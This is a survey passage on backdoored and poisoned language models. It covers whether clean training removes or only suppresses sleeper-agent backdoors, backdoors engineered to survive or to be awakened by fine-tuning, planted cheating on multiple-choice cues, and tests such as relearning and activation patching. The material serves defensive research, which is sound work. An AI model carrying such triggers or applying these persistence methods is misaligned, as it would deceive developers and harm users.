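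The replication is also weak evidence that smaller models can retain backdoors better, since the only model that resisted both methods had 8 billion weights. But the earlier failures with 13-billion-weight models suggest the opposite. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary SFT removed those backdoors with little damage to the models. They conclude that a robust backdoor is harder to plant than the original paper might suggest.

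The starting models also differed, since Hubinger and colleagues used one trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The behaviour a backdoor triggers probably doesn't determine whether it survives, because the replication's researchers also planted backdoors with harmless behaviours in the 8B model and got similar results.

The learning rate of the cleaning run strongly affected how many steps it took to silence the backdoors. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training silenced the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. Even with each step weighted by its learning rate, the run at the lower rate needed more than three times as much training.

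High learning rates also damage the model. The researchers call the loss of ability in their successful runs fairly substantial, though they expect further training could restore most of it. They were less successful with the most robust 8B model, even when they updated all its weights instead of training an adapter. At an especially high rate, pirate training cut the model's triggered behaviour to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary SFT at the same rate had no effect on the backdoor.

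### Pirate training and returning backdoors

Pirate training probably works because a model that learns to talk like a pirate on ordinary prompts also does so on prompts with the trigger, where the pirate answer replaces the repeated phrase. Ordinary SFT requires much less change, because the model already answers normally when the trigger is absent. It can therefore fit the new examples without changing its response to the trigger.

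The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even when they had updated all the weights in pirate training and used only a small adapter to restore normal speech. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing the link between trigger and phrase from the weights, although the link had seemed gone in every test of the pirate model.

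People disagreed about whether this counts as a success for the defender. A reader of the replication objected that *Sleeper Agents* would have been about as worrying if it had reported the same result, that pirate speech silences the backdoor but normal speech brings it back. One of the researchers conceded that the backdoor was still in the weights and suggested that complete removal may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English either.

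The objection matters in practice because few developers want to release an assistant that talks like a pirate. Most would have to restore normal speech, which is the step that brought the backdoor back. Training the model into a style the developer was happy to keep would avoid the problem only until a customer fine-tuned the model into another style.

Backdoors sometimes also returned with no change in the training data. In several runs of ordinary SFT, the triggered phrase disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers show eight such runs. In some, the training error jumped as the backdoor began to return, but in others there was no warning sign. They could not predict or prevent these returns, which were much less common in pirate training. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was suppressed could measure an ASR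 near zero and believe that the cleaning had worked, although the backdoor might have returned within a few hundred more steps.

### Clean training after a smaller dose

Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoors used much smaller doses of poisoned data and were less durable. Training on 100,000 clean examples almost completely suppressed them, regardless of how many poisoned examples came first. At the stated batch size of 32, the clean training took about 3,100 gradient steps (a figure caption gives 32,000, which is inconsistent with these numbers).

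The backdoor faded even though the clean examples included neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, and so did not target it as safety training might. The experiment differed from *Sleeper Agents* in dose, model and behaviour, which may explain the apparently conflicting results. Souly and colleagues taught the model to comply with harmful requests, which required overriding refusals it had learned earlier. Hubinger and colleagues started from a model trained only for helpfulness, so less of its earlier training may have worked against the backdoor.

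### Tool-using agents

Developers often build agents on someone else's model. Zhan and colleagues cite Cursor, a programming-tools company that trained its Composer 2 agent from Kimi K2.5, another company's open model. If the original model has a backdoor, the developer trains on top of it without knowing.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether further supervised fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor that makes an agent send a user's data to an attacker. After this training, the attack success rate was still above 90% in customer service with software tools (τ-Bench) and 100% in web browsing (WebArena). The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer would have seen no sign of a problem.

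The poisoning rates for these backdoors were high, at 50% for customer service and 25% for web browsing. The customer service rate meant about 2,000 poisoned examples by the paper's counting method, although 100 had been enough for an attack success rate of 97%.

The cleaning was also limited in the customer service test. The largest clean set had 5,000 examples, only 70 of them from the airline tasks on which the researchers tested the agent. They made two passes through this data in batches of 32, or about 310 steps, at a tenth of the learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor. The high attack success rate therefore shows that brief training on clean data at a low learning rate leaves a strong backdoor in place, but longer training might have weakened it.

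The web browsing test provides stronger evidence. Boisvert and colleagues trained the poisoned model again on the same dataset, without the poisoned examples and at roughly the original learning rate. The clean examples showed the correct action on the same kinds of pages where the trigger had caused the wrong one, but the attack success rate didn't change. The model had already learned these correct actions when it learned the backdoor, so training on them again may have had little effect. The training may also have been too short, since even two full passes through all 45,000 examples would have taken only about 700 steps.

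Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer service agent that had been poisoned at a rate of 5% and trained it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. After three passes, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. They point out that a reward for the outcome alone cannot discourage a leak if the agent still completes the task, and suggest that future work try rewards for individual steps, which could penalise the leak itself. In this experiment, however, there would have been no leaks to penalise, because the trigger never appeared in the training tasks.

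Zhan and colleagues' agents lost most of their backdoor in SFT, as described earlier, but the remainder also survived reinforcement learning. The ASR fluctuated during SFT, and in the 7-billion-weight model, a longer run on the same data lowered it further but not to zero. When the researchers placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task, the ASR of their 30-billion-weight model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of only six prompts out of 100. The smaller models showed no such rise with the same kind of backdoor, but the ASR of a strengthened version, described below, rose from 34% to 42% in the 7-billion-weight model.

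Another weakness of the 30-billion-parameter result is that the backdoored model was much worse at programming than the clean one. The clean model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, while the backdoored model solved only 6.7%, and 4.7% after all the developer's training. Any developer who compared the two would have noticed the difference. The two smaller models could not solve any of the problems before the researchers fine-tuned them, so they can't be used to measure how much the backdoor reduced performance.

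### Backdoors built to last

An attacker who expects further training can prepare for it. Two studies do this by controlling how clean training affects the backdoor. Let L_b be the model's average error on triggered prompts when the malicious answer counts as correct, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor. One small step of clean training at learning rate η changes it to approximately

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

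where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor error and g_c the gradient of the error on clean data. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and a clean step makes the backdoor stronger. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the backdoor weaker, and if they are unrelated, it has almost no effect.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, searched for triggers that align the two gradients. They used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and a backdoor that made the models refuse to classify the sentiment of a text. They then trained the models on clean sentiment data, followed by programming and mathematics problems.

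An ordinary trigger made of rare words lost much of its effect after training on the clean sentiment data alone. Its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 46% to zero in the largest. With the specially chosen triggers, the rate was 99% to 100% after both rounds of training. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the specially chosen one.

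A high ASR at release did not predict this durability. Cui and colleagues also chose some triggers only to make the backdoor easy to learn. Backdoors with these triggers had an ASR of 100% at release in all three models, but between 15% and 29% after both rounds of clean training. A backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly worked only about half to two-thirds of the time at first, but clean training changed that rate little.

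The near-perfect persistence depended on mixing some of the clean sentiment data back into the second round, as developers do when they want a model to keep an earlier skill. Without that data, the ASR in the largest model fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary sentiment questions fell to 81%. The backdoor and the skill had become linked, so protecting the skill also protected the backdoor. This kind of backdoor is therefore less durable if the model's new owner doesn't try to preserve the old skill.

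Zhan and colleagues started from the same idea but changed the model instead of the trigger. They first compared versions of a backdoored model that differed in either the backdoor's strength or its compatibility with clean training, with the other held roughly constant. Versions with a stronger or more compatible backdoor had a higher attack success rate after clean supervised fine-tuning. They then trained the backdoored models further to increase both properties before release.

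In the 7-billion-weight model, this raised the ASR from 20% to 74% after SFT and from 20% to 76% after reinforcement learning. The gain after SFT was smaller in the largest model (from 7% to 37%) and smallest in the 3-billion-weight model (from 8% to 21%). The researchers used separate programming tasks for the attack and the later clean training, so the attacker did not need the developer's data. Results with ordinary backdoors may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

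### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender does not know. They added a second backdoor with a known trigger to the poisoned agent, then trained the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights, and the two backdoors always had different triggers and actions.

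The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 attempts. In 56 of these, it erased the original, which here means the agent performed the original action on at most about 5% of triggered prompts. The original backdoor fully persisted in 15 cases and partly persisted in 10. In the other 19, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer performed the original action. In 8 of those, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time.

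The researchers could tell whether an agent recognized a trigger, even if it didn't act on it, because they had trained the agents to announce each trigger with a set phrase before acting. An agent that still gave the phrase but did not act had kept part of the backdoor. The attack success rate would not have shown this, since it counts only the action.

Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the first. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training examples showed the agent completing the user's task despite the second trigger, and in 14 of 18 runs when they showed it announcing the trigger and declining to act on it. These are good results for a defender who knows nothing about the original backdoor, but they measure only behaviour, so the backdoor might still return under further training, as it did after pirate training.

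Backdoors were harder to erase when several were planted together. In agents with two to four original backdoors, adding a new one erased only 36% of the originals. An attacker could therefore plant extra backdoors to make it more likely that some survive. However, if the defender knew the trigger for one of the originals, unlearning that backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

The original backdoor never fully persisted when the second one had the same type of trigger, such as another place name. This might help a defender who can guess the type. But backdoors with the same type of trigger also made the agent give the same announcement, which probably helped the second backdoor replace the first. A real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce anything, so the result may not hold for ordinary backdoors.

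### What predicts survival

Within one model, the length of backdoor training helps predict how well the backdoor survives. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* compared 70B models saved at six points during that training, from 100 steps to the end, and found that longer training generally made the backdoor more robust to cleaning. Once the ASR reaches 100%, it no longer measures this difference. If a model gives the malicious answer a probability of 99%, its error L_b is about 0.01, and at 99.99% it is about 0.0001. Both models would look equally compromised in a test of 100 prompts, but the second has a much stronger backdoor, which is harder for clean training to remove.

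Training length doesn't reliably predict how well a backdoor survives across different models. The most robust backdoor in the Llama replication had the least training, at 778 steps. The text of the poisoned examples may matter too. Huang and colleagues took five of their most persistent backdoors and planted them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but later training erased four of the five. They present this only as a tendency, and some decline was likely in any repetition because they had selected the backdoors that survived best.

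Overlap between the clean data and the triggered inputs also matters, but it is not enough by itself to weaken a backdoor. Clean web-browsing data closely resembled the triggered inputs of Boisvert and colleagues, yet had no effect. Pirate answers to general questions had a large effect, as did the corrective examples that taught models to answer German questions in English. Both required the model to learn a new response that could carry over to triggered prompts. This account fits the ordinary backdoors of Cui and colleagues less well, because clean data of a familiar kind almost erased two of the three. However, those models were very small, and in one of them the backdoor had worked less than half the time even before the clean training.

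The learning rate of the clean training is the easiest of these factors for a developer to control, and it may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. This product is about 0.16 for the clean run that almost stopped Souly and colleagues' backdoor from working, and at most 0.0003 for Boisvert and colleagues' customer service agents, about 500 times less.

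Even this measure understates the effect of a high learning rate, as the pirate runs showed. The reason may be that the approximation for L_b holds only for small steps, and its error can grow with the square of the step size. One step three times as large can therefore disturb the backdoor up to nine times as much as a single small step, or three times as much as three small steps together. Large steps can disturb everything else the model has learned in the same way, which is consistent with the Llama models' loss of general ability after cleaning at high rates.

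## Tests of whether a silent backdoor is gone or only suppressed

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero after clean training means only that the triggered behaviour did not appear in the sampled answers. If a model gives no malicious answer to 1,000 triggered prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A model with that rate would have about a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in its next 1,000 encounters with the trigger.

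The ASR also doesn't show how close a model is to misbehaving. Suppose clean training lowers the probability of the malicious answer from 99% to one in a million, while in a model that never had the backdoor it is one in a trillion. Both models would pass any practical ASR test, but the first would probably need less training to start giving the malicious answer.

A trigger can also keep a strong effect that the ASR doesn't measure. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong option whenever the prompt contained a cue pointing to it. They then tried to undo this with gradient ascent, which makes the cheating answers less likely. Among questions the model could answer without the cue, the share on which the cue switched its answer to the planted one fell from 71.9%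 to 0.6%. But the cue still stopped the model from answering properly. After gradient ascent, the model answered only 0.7% of all questions correctly with the cue, compared with 39.5% without it.

Four kinds of test can reveal more than the attack success rate (ASR). A tester can retrain the model on a small amount of poisoned data, train it on unrelated data, search for other inputs that bring the backdoor behaviour back, or examine the model's internal values.

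### A relearning test with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented to show how a relearning test compares a cleaned model with models that never had the backdoor.

| Poisoned examples | Backdoored, then cleaned | Never backdoored, same clean training | Never backdoored, no clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 42% | 1% | 3% |
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 28% |
| 40 | 93% | 38% | 80% |
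| 60 | 95% | 80% | 91% |

All three models start at zero, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them. The cleaned model reaches 80% after 20 poisoned examples and the model with the same clean training after 60. The saving is

1 − 20/60 = 67%

so clean training had mostly suppressed this imaginary backdoor, not removed it.

The last column shows how a poor comparison can mislead. Suppose a second cleaned model needs 40 examples. That is a third fewer than the model that had the same clean training, so part of the backdoor survived. A tester who compared it only with the model that had no clean training would find no reduction and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

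Suppose a cleaned model relearns its backdoor from about 20 examples, while a model that was never poisoned needs about 60. The cleaned model may have kept the link between trigger and behaviour, or only a greater tendency to perform the behaviour. To find out which, the tester can teach it the same behaviour with a new trigger. If that takes nearly 60 examples, the old link survived. If it takes about 20, the faster relearning has little to do with the old trigger.

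A model can also relearn the backdoor slowly even though the old link is still in the weights. This can happen if the clean training included the trigger with correct answers, because the model may have learned a new response that competes with the old one. The comparison model should therefore train on those same triggered examples. The dose also has to be small and the learning rate moderate, or both models will learn the backdoor almost at once and the difference between them will disappear.

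### Giving a silenced model a second dose

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* offers the best-known evidence that DPO only suppresses a backdoor planted in SFT. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 SFT examples, including 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. They poisoned some of these refusals by adding a trigger to the example and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of them, or 90 examples, raised the attack success rate above 90%. Clean DPO then reduced it to nearly zero at every model size, and to zero in the smallest model even when 4% of the refusals had been poisoned.

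The researchers then poisoned the DPO data too, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs whose prompts contained the trigger. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

When SFT included about 22 poisoned examples, poisoning 1% of the DPO data was enough to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Without those examples, 2% of the DPO data had to be poisoned. The model poisoned at both stages also reached a high ASR in fewer steps than the one poisoned at 1.5% in DPO alone. The researchers conclude that clean DPO had deactivated the SFT backdoor without eliminating it.

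The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because the second dose of poisoned pairs was in the DPO data from the start rather than added after clean DPO. The model still had a working backdoor when DPO began. The result shows that a small second dose can stop DPO from suppressing a backdoor, but it does not show what remains in a model after clean DPO.

Another of their experiments does have the right order. A Llama model went through poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model trained on human preferences. The backdoor did not return, even though 5% of the reward model's training data was poisoned. When PPO directly followed poisoned SFT, the same share of poison kept the backdoor working in the larger models, so the clean DPO had made a difference.

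This might mean that DPO removed the backdoor, but PPO is a weak test for remnants. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives at least occasionally. If the silenced model never gives a harmful answer to the trigger, the poisoned reward model has nothing to reward. Poisoning the reward model alone also gave an ASR near zero, so this amount of reward-model poisoning could hardly teach any model the behaviour. Training on a few poisoned SFT examples after clean DPO would have been a better test.

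He et al. did retrain their models after suppressing the behaviour. They had planted the cheating habit with 2,000 examples, 1,600 of which contained a cue, and suppressed it with 1,000 other questions that had both a cue and the right answer. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, and with their own variant, PEARL. In PEARL, the model often has to continue from the middle of an old cheating answer, and is rewarded for still reaching the right option. PEARL is based on the idea that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that gets past them can return to its old behaviour.

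The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. Each figure is the share of questions on which the cue changed the model's answer from the correct one to the planted one.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

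PEARL lasted best here, but in Qwen3-4B, SFT held up better against 2,000 cheating examples, perhaps because it could target the cue directly. PEARL's advantage was larger for a behaviour without a trigger. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then suppressed the behaviour with general safety data. After retraining on 18,000 insecure examples, the share of harmful answers was 14.8% with SFT, 6.3% with GRPO and below 2% with PEARL.

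These figures rank the methods, but they don't show whether any of them left the cheating habit in the weights. GPT-OSS-20B followed the cue on 26.1% of questions before it was trained to cheat, and on 70.3% after the first 2,000 examples. The suppressed models reached only 22 to 36% after another 2,000. If the training settings were comparable, these models relearned the habit more slowly than the original model learned it, whereas a leftover backdoor should make relearning faster. But suppression had trained them to resist these cues, so a fair comparison needs a model that never learned to cheat but went through the same suppression.

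The clearest cases of fast relearning come from image models. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, planted ten kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and cleaned it with several published methods. They then briefly fine-tuned the cleaned models on data containing a few poisoned images. With one method, SAU, the average ASR was 10.8% after cleaning, but retuning raised it to 77.7%. With their own method, it rose only from 3.9% to 12.5%, although the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. They report that clean models strongly resist the same retuning, which means that much of the backdoor that returned must have survived the cleaning.

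Cleaning a model with the real trigger did not always remove the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues used real triggered images with correct labels, the ASR of a backdoor triggered by faint reflections fell to 2.6%, then rose to 70.8% after retuning. They also tested vision transformers and CLIP, which matches images with captions, but left language models to future work.

Their theory helps explain why the relearning test adds information. They call a backdoor completely unlearned if the cleaned model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both ordinary and triggered inputs. To work out how to achieve this, they use a linear approximation, in which changing the weights by Δθ changes the output for input x by

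Δf(x) = ∇f(x) · Δθ

with the gradient ∇f(x) fixed throughout training. In this approximation, two models with identical outputs would also relearn a backdoor at identical speed, even if their weights differed. So when a cleaned network relearns faster than a clean one, either its outputs were not really identical, only its top-ranked answers, or training had changed its gradients. A tester who looks only at the ASR would miss both.

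### Returning after unrelated training

If a backdoor returns during training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, the link between them must still have been in the weights, since the new data couldn't have supplied it. In one clear case, the repeated phrase returned when pirate-speaking models learned to talk normally again. In the table above, training on unrelated reasoning data roughly doubled the rate of cheating under every method, although the rates stayed well below the original model's.

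General drift can look like a returning backdoor. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, so a rise in harmful answers is weak evidence of a backdoor unless it is compared with the change in a model that was never backdoored. Further training on reasoning data had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B, lowering its cheating rate to 5.2% after GRPO had badly damaged the model and left the rate at 74.8%.

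An attacker can also design a model so that ordinary fine-tuning brings out the bad behaviour. Chen, Ding and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, observe that earlier work mostly treated clean fine-tuning as a defence. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, turned it into the trigger. Their attacker has full access to a model and trains it before publishing it, by minimising

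L(θ) = λ₁ · KL(θ, θ_ref) + λ₂ · L_adv(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · L_adv(θ + ε)

The first term keeps the published model θ close to a harmless reference model, so that it passes safety tests. In the second, ft(θ) is the model after 50 simulated steps of a user's fine-tuning, and L_adv is low if that model misbehaves. The third trains for the same misbehaviour after small random changes ε to the weights, so that the attack also works with training the attacker did not simulate. The constants λ weight the three terms.

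Researchers fine-tuned the attacked models for 2,000 steps on four harmless datasets. One attack made Phi-2 insert a company's name into its answers, and another made a Llama model with 3 billion weights comply with harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Company name, attacked Phi-2 | Harmful compliance, attacked Llama | Harmful compliance, ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
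| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

Before fine-tuning, neither attacked model looked worse than an ordinary one. Most of these behaviours are not strictly backdoors, because after fine-tuning they need no trigger in the input. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a true backdoor, which stays dormant until the model is fine-tuned and then depends on a keyword in the prompt.

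The general instructions in the table taught Phi-2 ordinary answers of the kind the attack was meant to change, so the company name hardly appeared. Training settings matter too. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, standard full fine-tuning on medical data brought out the company name in 43.6% of answers, compared with 8.8% when a low-rank adapter was used. Doubling the learning rate cut the figure to 0.6%, and dividing it by five cut it to 4.8%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust, and it did survive changes to many settings in weakened form, but a tester who tried one dataset at one learning rate could easily miss it.

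*All-in-One* (2026) found the same in a larger model, although its attack was not designed to respond to fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned an attacked Llama model with 8 billion weights on encyclopedia text, the ASR of its hidden backdoor reached 93% within 100 steps and stayed high. On programming data, it peaked at about 14% and then fell to zero. This test can therefore show that a backdoor was only suppressed, but not that it is gone, because fine-tuning on different data might still bring it back.

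Gloaguen and colleagues suggest a check that takes less work, adding random noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision and then testing the model again. This exposes the backdoor in their own attack, but they had trained it to respond to noise. There is less reason to expect the check to expose a backdoor from ordinary data poisoning. Their attack also requires control of the whole training procedure, so it doesn't show that someone who only posts web pages could deliberately make a backdoor dormant.

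### Searching for other inputs

A cleaned model may ignore the original trigger and still respond to a modified one. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an attack that only sends queries to the cleaned image model. For each image, it searches for a small change that brings back the planted label. After cleaning with SAU, the attack worked on 45.7% of images on average, compared with 10.8% for the original triggers. With their own cleaning method, the attack's average was 5.8%.

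A search can find inputs that cause bad behavior even in a model with no backdoor, since carefully chosen prompts can make many language models break their rules, just as small changes to an image can fool almost any image classifier. To tell whether a backdoor survived, the tester has to run an equally long search on a model that was never backdoored and compare the results. A failed search is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because adversarial training sometimes taught the sleeper-agent models to distinguish the real trigger from similar strings.

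Inputs can also reveal a weak remnant of a backdoor if the tester measures how harmful the answers are, not just whether the attack succeeds. In another experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, one attacker poisoned Llama's SFT data with one trigger, and a second attacker poisoned its DPO data with a different one. A clean reward model then scored the answers to harmful requests, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The slightly lower score with the SFT trigger suggests that the SFT backdoor left a small effect, but the model might also have reacted slightly to any added phrase, because it had just learned to give harmful answers after one. Testing an unrelated phrase of the same kind would have helped distinguish these explanations.

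### Looking at internal values

Inspecting a model's activations should work even when its output looks normal. A tester can give the same triggered prompts to the cleaned model and a model that was never backdoored, then compare their activations. If the backdoor is gone, the trigger should affect both in much the same way. A difference is harder to interpret, because a model can represent an odd string distinctly without responding harmfully.

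Internal measures can also disagree with relearning tests. Zhu and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how closely a cleaned model's internal response to the trigger resembles that of the backdoored model. They take their own method's low scores as evidence of thorough removal. For one backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image, the model cleaned with SAU scored 0.04 and the one cleaned with their method scored 0.19, which suggests that SAU was more thorough. But after retuning, the backdoor's ASR was 73.5% in the SAU model and only 7.0% in the other. The scores and the retuning results may come from separate training runs.

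*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides another internal measure. They studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. In two, from the Gaperon family, the developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other backdoors by continuing pretraining for 50 steps. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger, using 20 batches of web text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation.

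Teaching a model to ignore one trigger often silenced its other backdoors as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, teaching the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, while training on the same amount of text without triggers had no effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were harder to silence this way and mostly kept working.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each part of the network moved during unlearning. For two unlearning runs i and j, they added up the differences over all parts ℓ:

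D = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

where d(ℓ) is the average change in the output of part ℓ on triggered text. A small D means that both runs changed the same parts by similar amounts. It doesn't mean that they changed them in the same direction, because each d(ℓ) is only a distance. The reference point is also another unlearned model, not one that never had the backdoor. The measure can therefore help predict which backdoors fall silent together, but it can't establish that any of them is gone.

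These comparisons all need the trigger, which a real defender usually doesn't have. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that works without it. The researchers fine-tune a harmless reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal values, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They explain in *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* that the flagged prompts are often only close to the trigger and don't set off the behaviour. These prompts are useful for finding a live backdoor, but to test removal with this method, someone would also have to show that the difference disappears when a backdoor is gone and remains when it is only silent.

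### Which tests cover which kind of backdoor

| Test | Backdoors from pretraining | Backdoors from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning compared with a clean model | None found | Image models; only incomplete versions in language models |
| Return under unrelated training | A related effect during clean SFT | Several language models |
| Search for other inputs after cleaning | None found | Image models |
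| Internal values after cleaning | Gaperon, without a never-backdoored model for comparison | Image models |

A literature search found no relearning test on a pretraining backdoor, although one may exist. The closest result is from Hu and colleagues, who observed ASR rise during clean SFT, but no clean training had suppressed that backdoor beforehand.

The missing test could be done without another long pretraining run. Someone could take the Pythia model whose backdoor Souly and colleagues silenced with corrective examples, give an unpoisoned checkpoint the same examples, then retrain both on poisoned data and compare how quickly they learn the backdoor. Planting this backdoor normally takes only about four batches of pure poison, so smaller batches or a lower share of poison would make a difference in speed easier to measure. Hu and colleagues also have suitable comparison models, because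 they gave an unpoisoned model of each size the same post-training as the poisoned ones.

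## Inside models backdoored during pretraining

Behavioural tests can show that a backdoor is active, but not which parts of the network produce it. Researchers who study the internals of models backdoored during pretraining mostly want to know whether the trigger works through new mechanisms or through parts the model already uses for ordinary text. Many proposed detectors search for unusual internal activity, so they might miss a backdoor that uses the same parts as ordinary text.

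### Layers, heads and the internal state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this state in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token. Each token's state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the final token's state has access to the whole input.

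### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which parts cause a behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as three runs. For a trigger that switches the output to French, they are:

1. The clean run. The model reads a text with the real trigger, and the researcher saves its internal values. ("Clean" here means intact, not free of poison.)
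2. The corrupted run. The model reads the same text with a fake trigger, and the researcher records how probable a French continuation is.
3. The patched run. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces the value of one component, such as a single attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

The effect of component l is the change in log-probability:

Δ(l) = log p(y | fake trigger, l patched) − log p(y | fake trigger)

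where y is the first token of the French continuation. If patching a head raises the probability of y from 0.1% to 2%, Δ is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the head carries nothing relevant, Δ is close to zero.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The guide also warns that a patch can raise the right answer's log-probability while making wrong answers more probable too, so this metric doesn't show whether the patch favours the right answer.

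### Two public families of test models

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, released a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. They inserted one of two triggers, each made of three Latin words, into ordinary English texts and continued the texts in French or German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, spread through the corpus so that the model saw each sample once. They tested the backdoors on 1,000 newer web documents.

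| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | ASR, French trigger | ASR, German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 4 trillion | 500 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 2 trillion | 83 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Souly and colleagues trained their 72 models on at most 40 tokens per weight, so Gaperon extends the evidence to models trained for much longer. It doesn't show the minimum amount of poison needed, because each trigger had about 100 times as many poisoned documents as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

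The number of poisoned tokens is less certain. Godey and colleagues give the poisoned share of all tokens as between 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, in a column labelled as percentages. The figures are more plausible as fractions, which would mean about 100 million poisoned tokens for the two triggers together, or 2,000 per sample. As percentages, they would mean only about 20 tokens per sample, fewer than the published examples contain.

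*Apertus* (2025), which describes a set of Swiss models, used far less poison. The developers wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, followed by a trigger string, and the assistant answers in German. Each conversation appeared twice in a corpus of more than 13 trillion tokens. The developers used little poison to avoid side effects, and added it only in pretraining to study whether it persists through realistic post-training.

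*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the backdoor trigger in preliminary tests, and suggests that there were too few examples. That would fit the experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor. The tests don't show whether the backdoor never formed or later training suppressed it. Researchers need a working backdoor to study how one operates, and the internal studies below all use Gaperon.

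### Attention heads shared with ordinary language use

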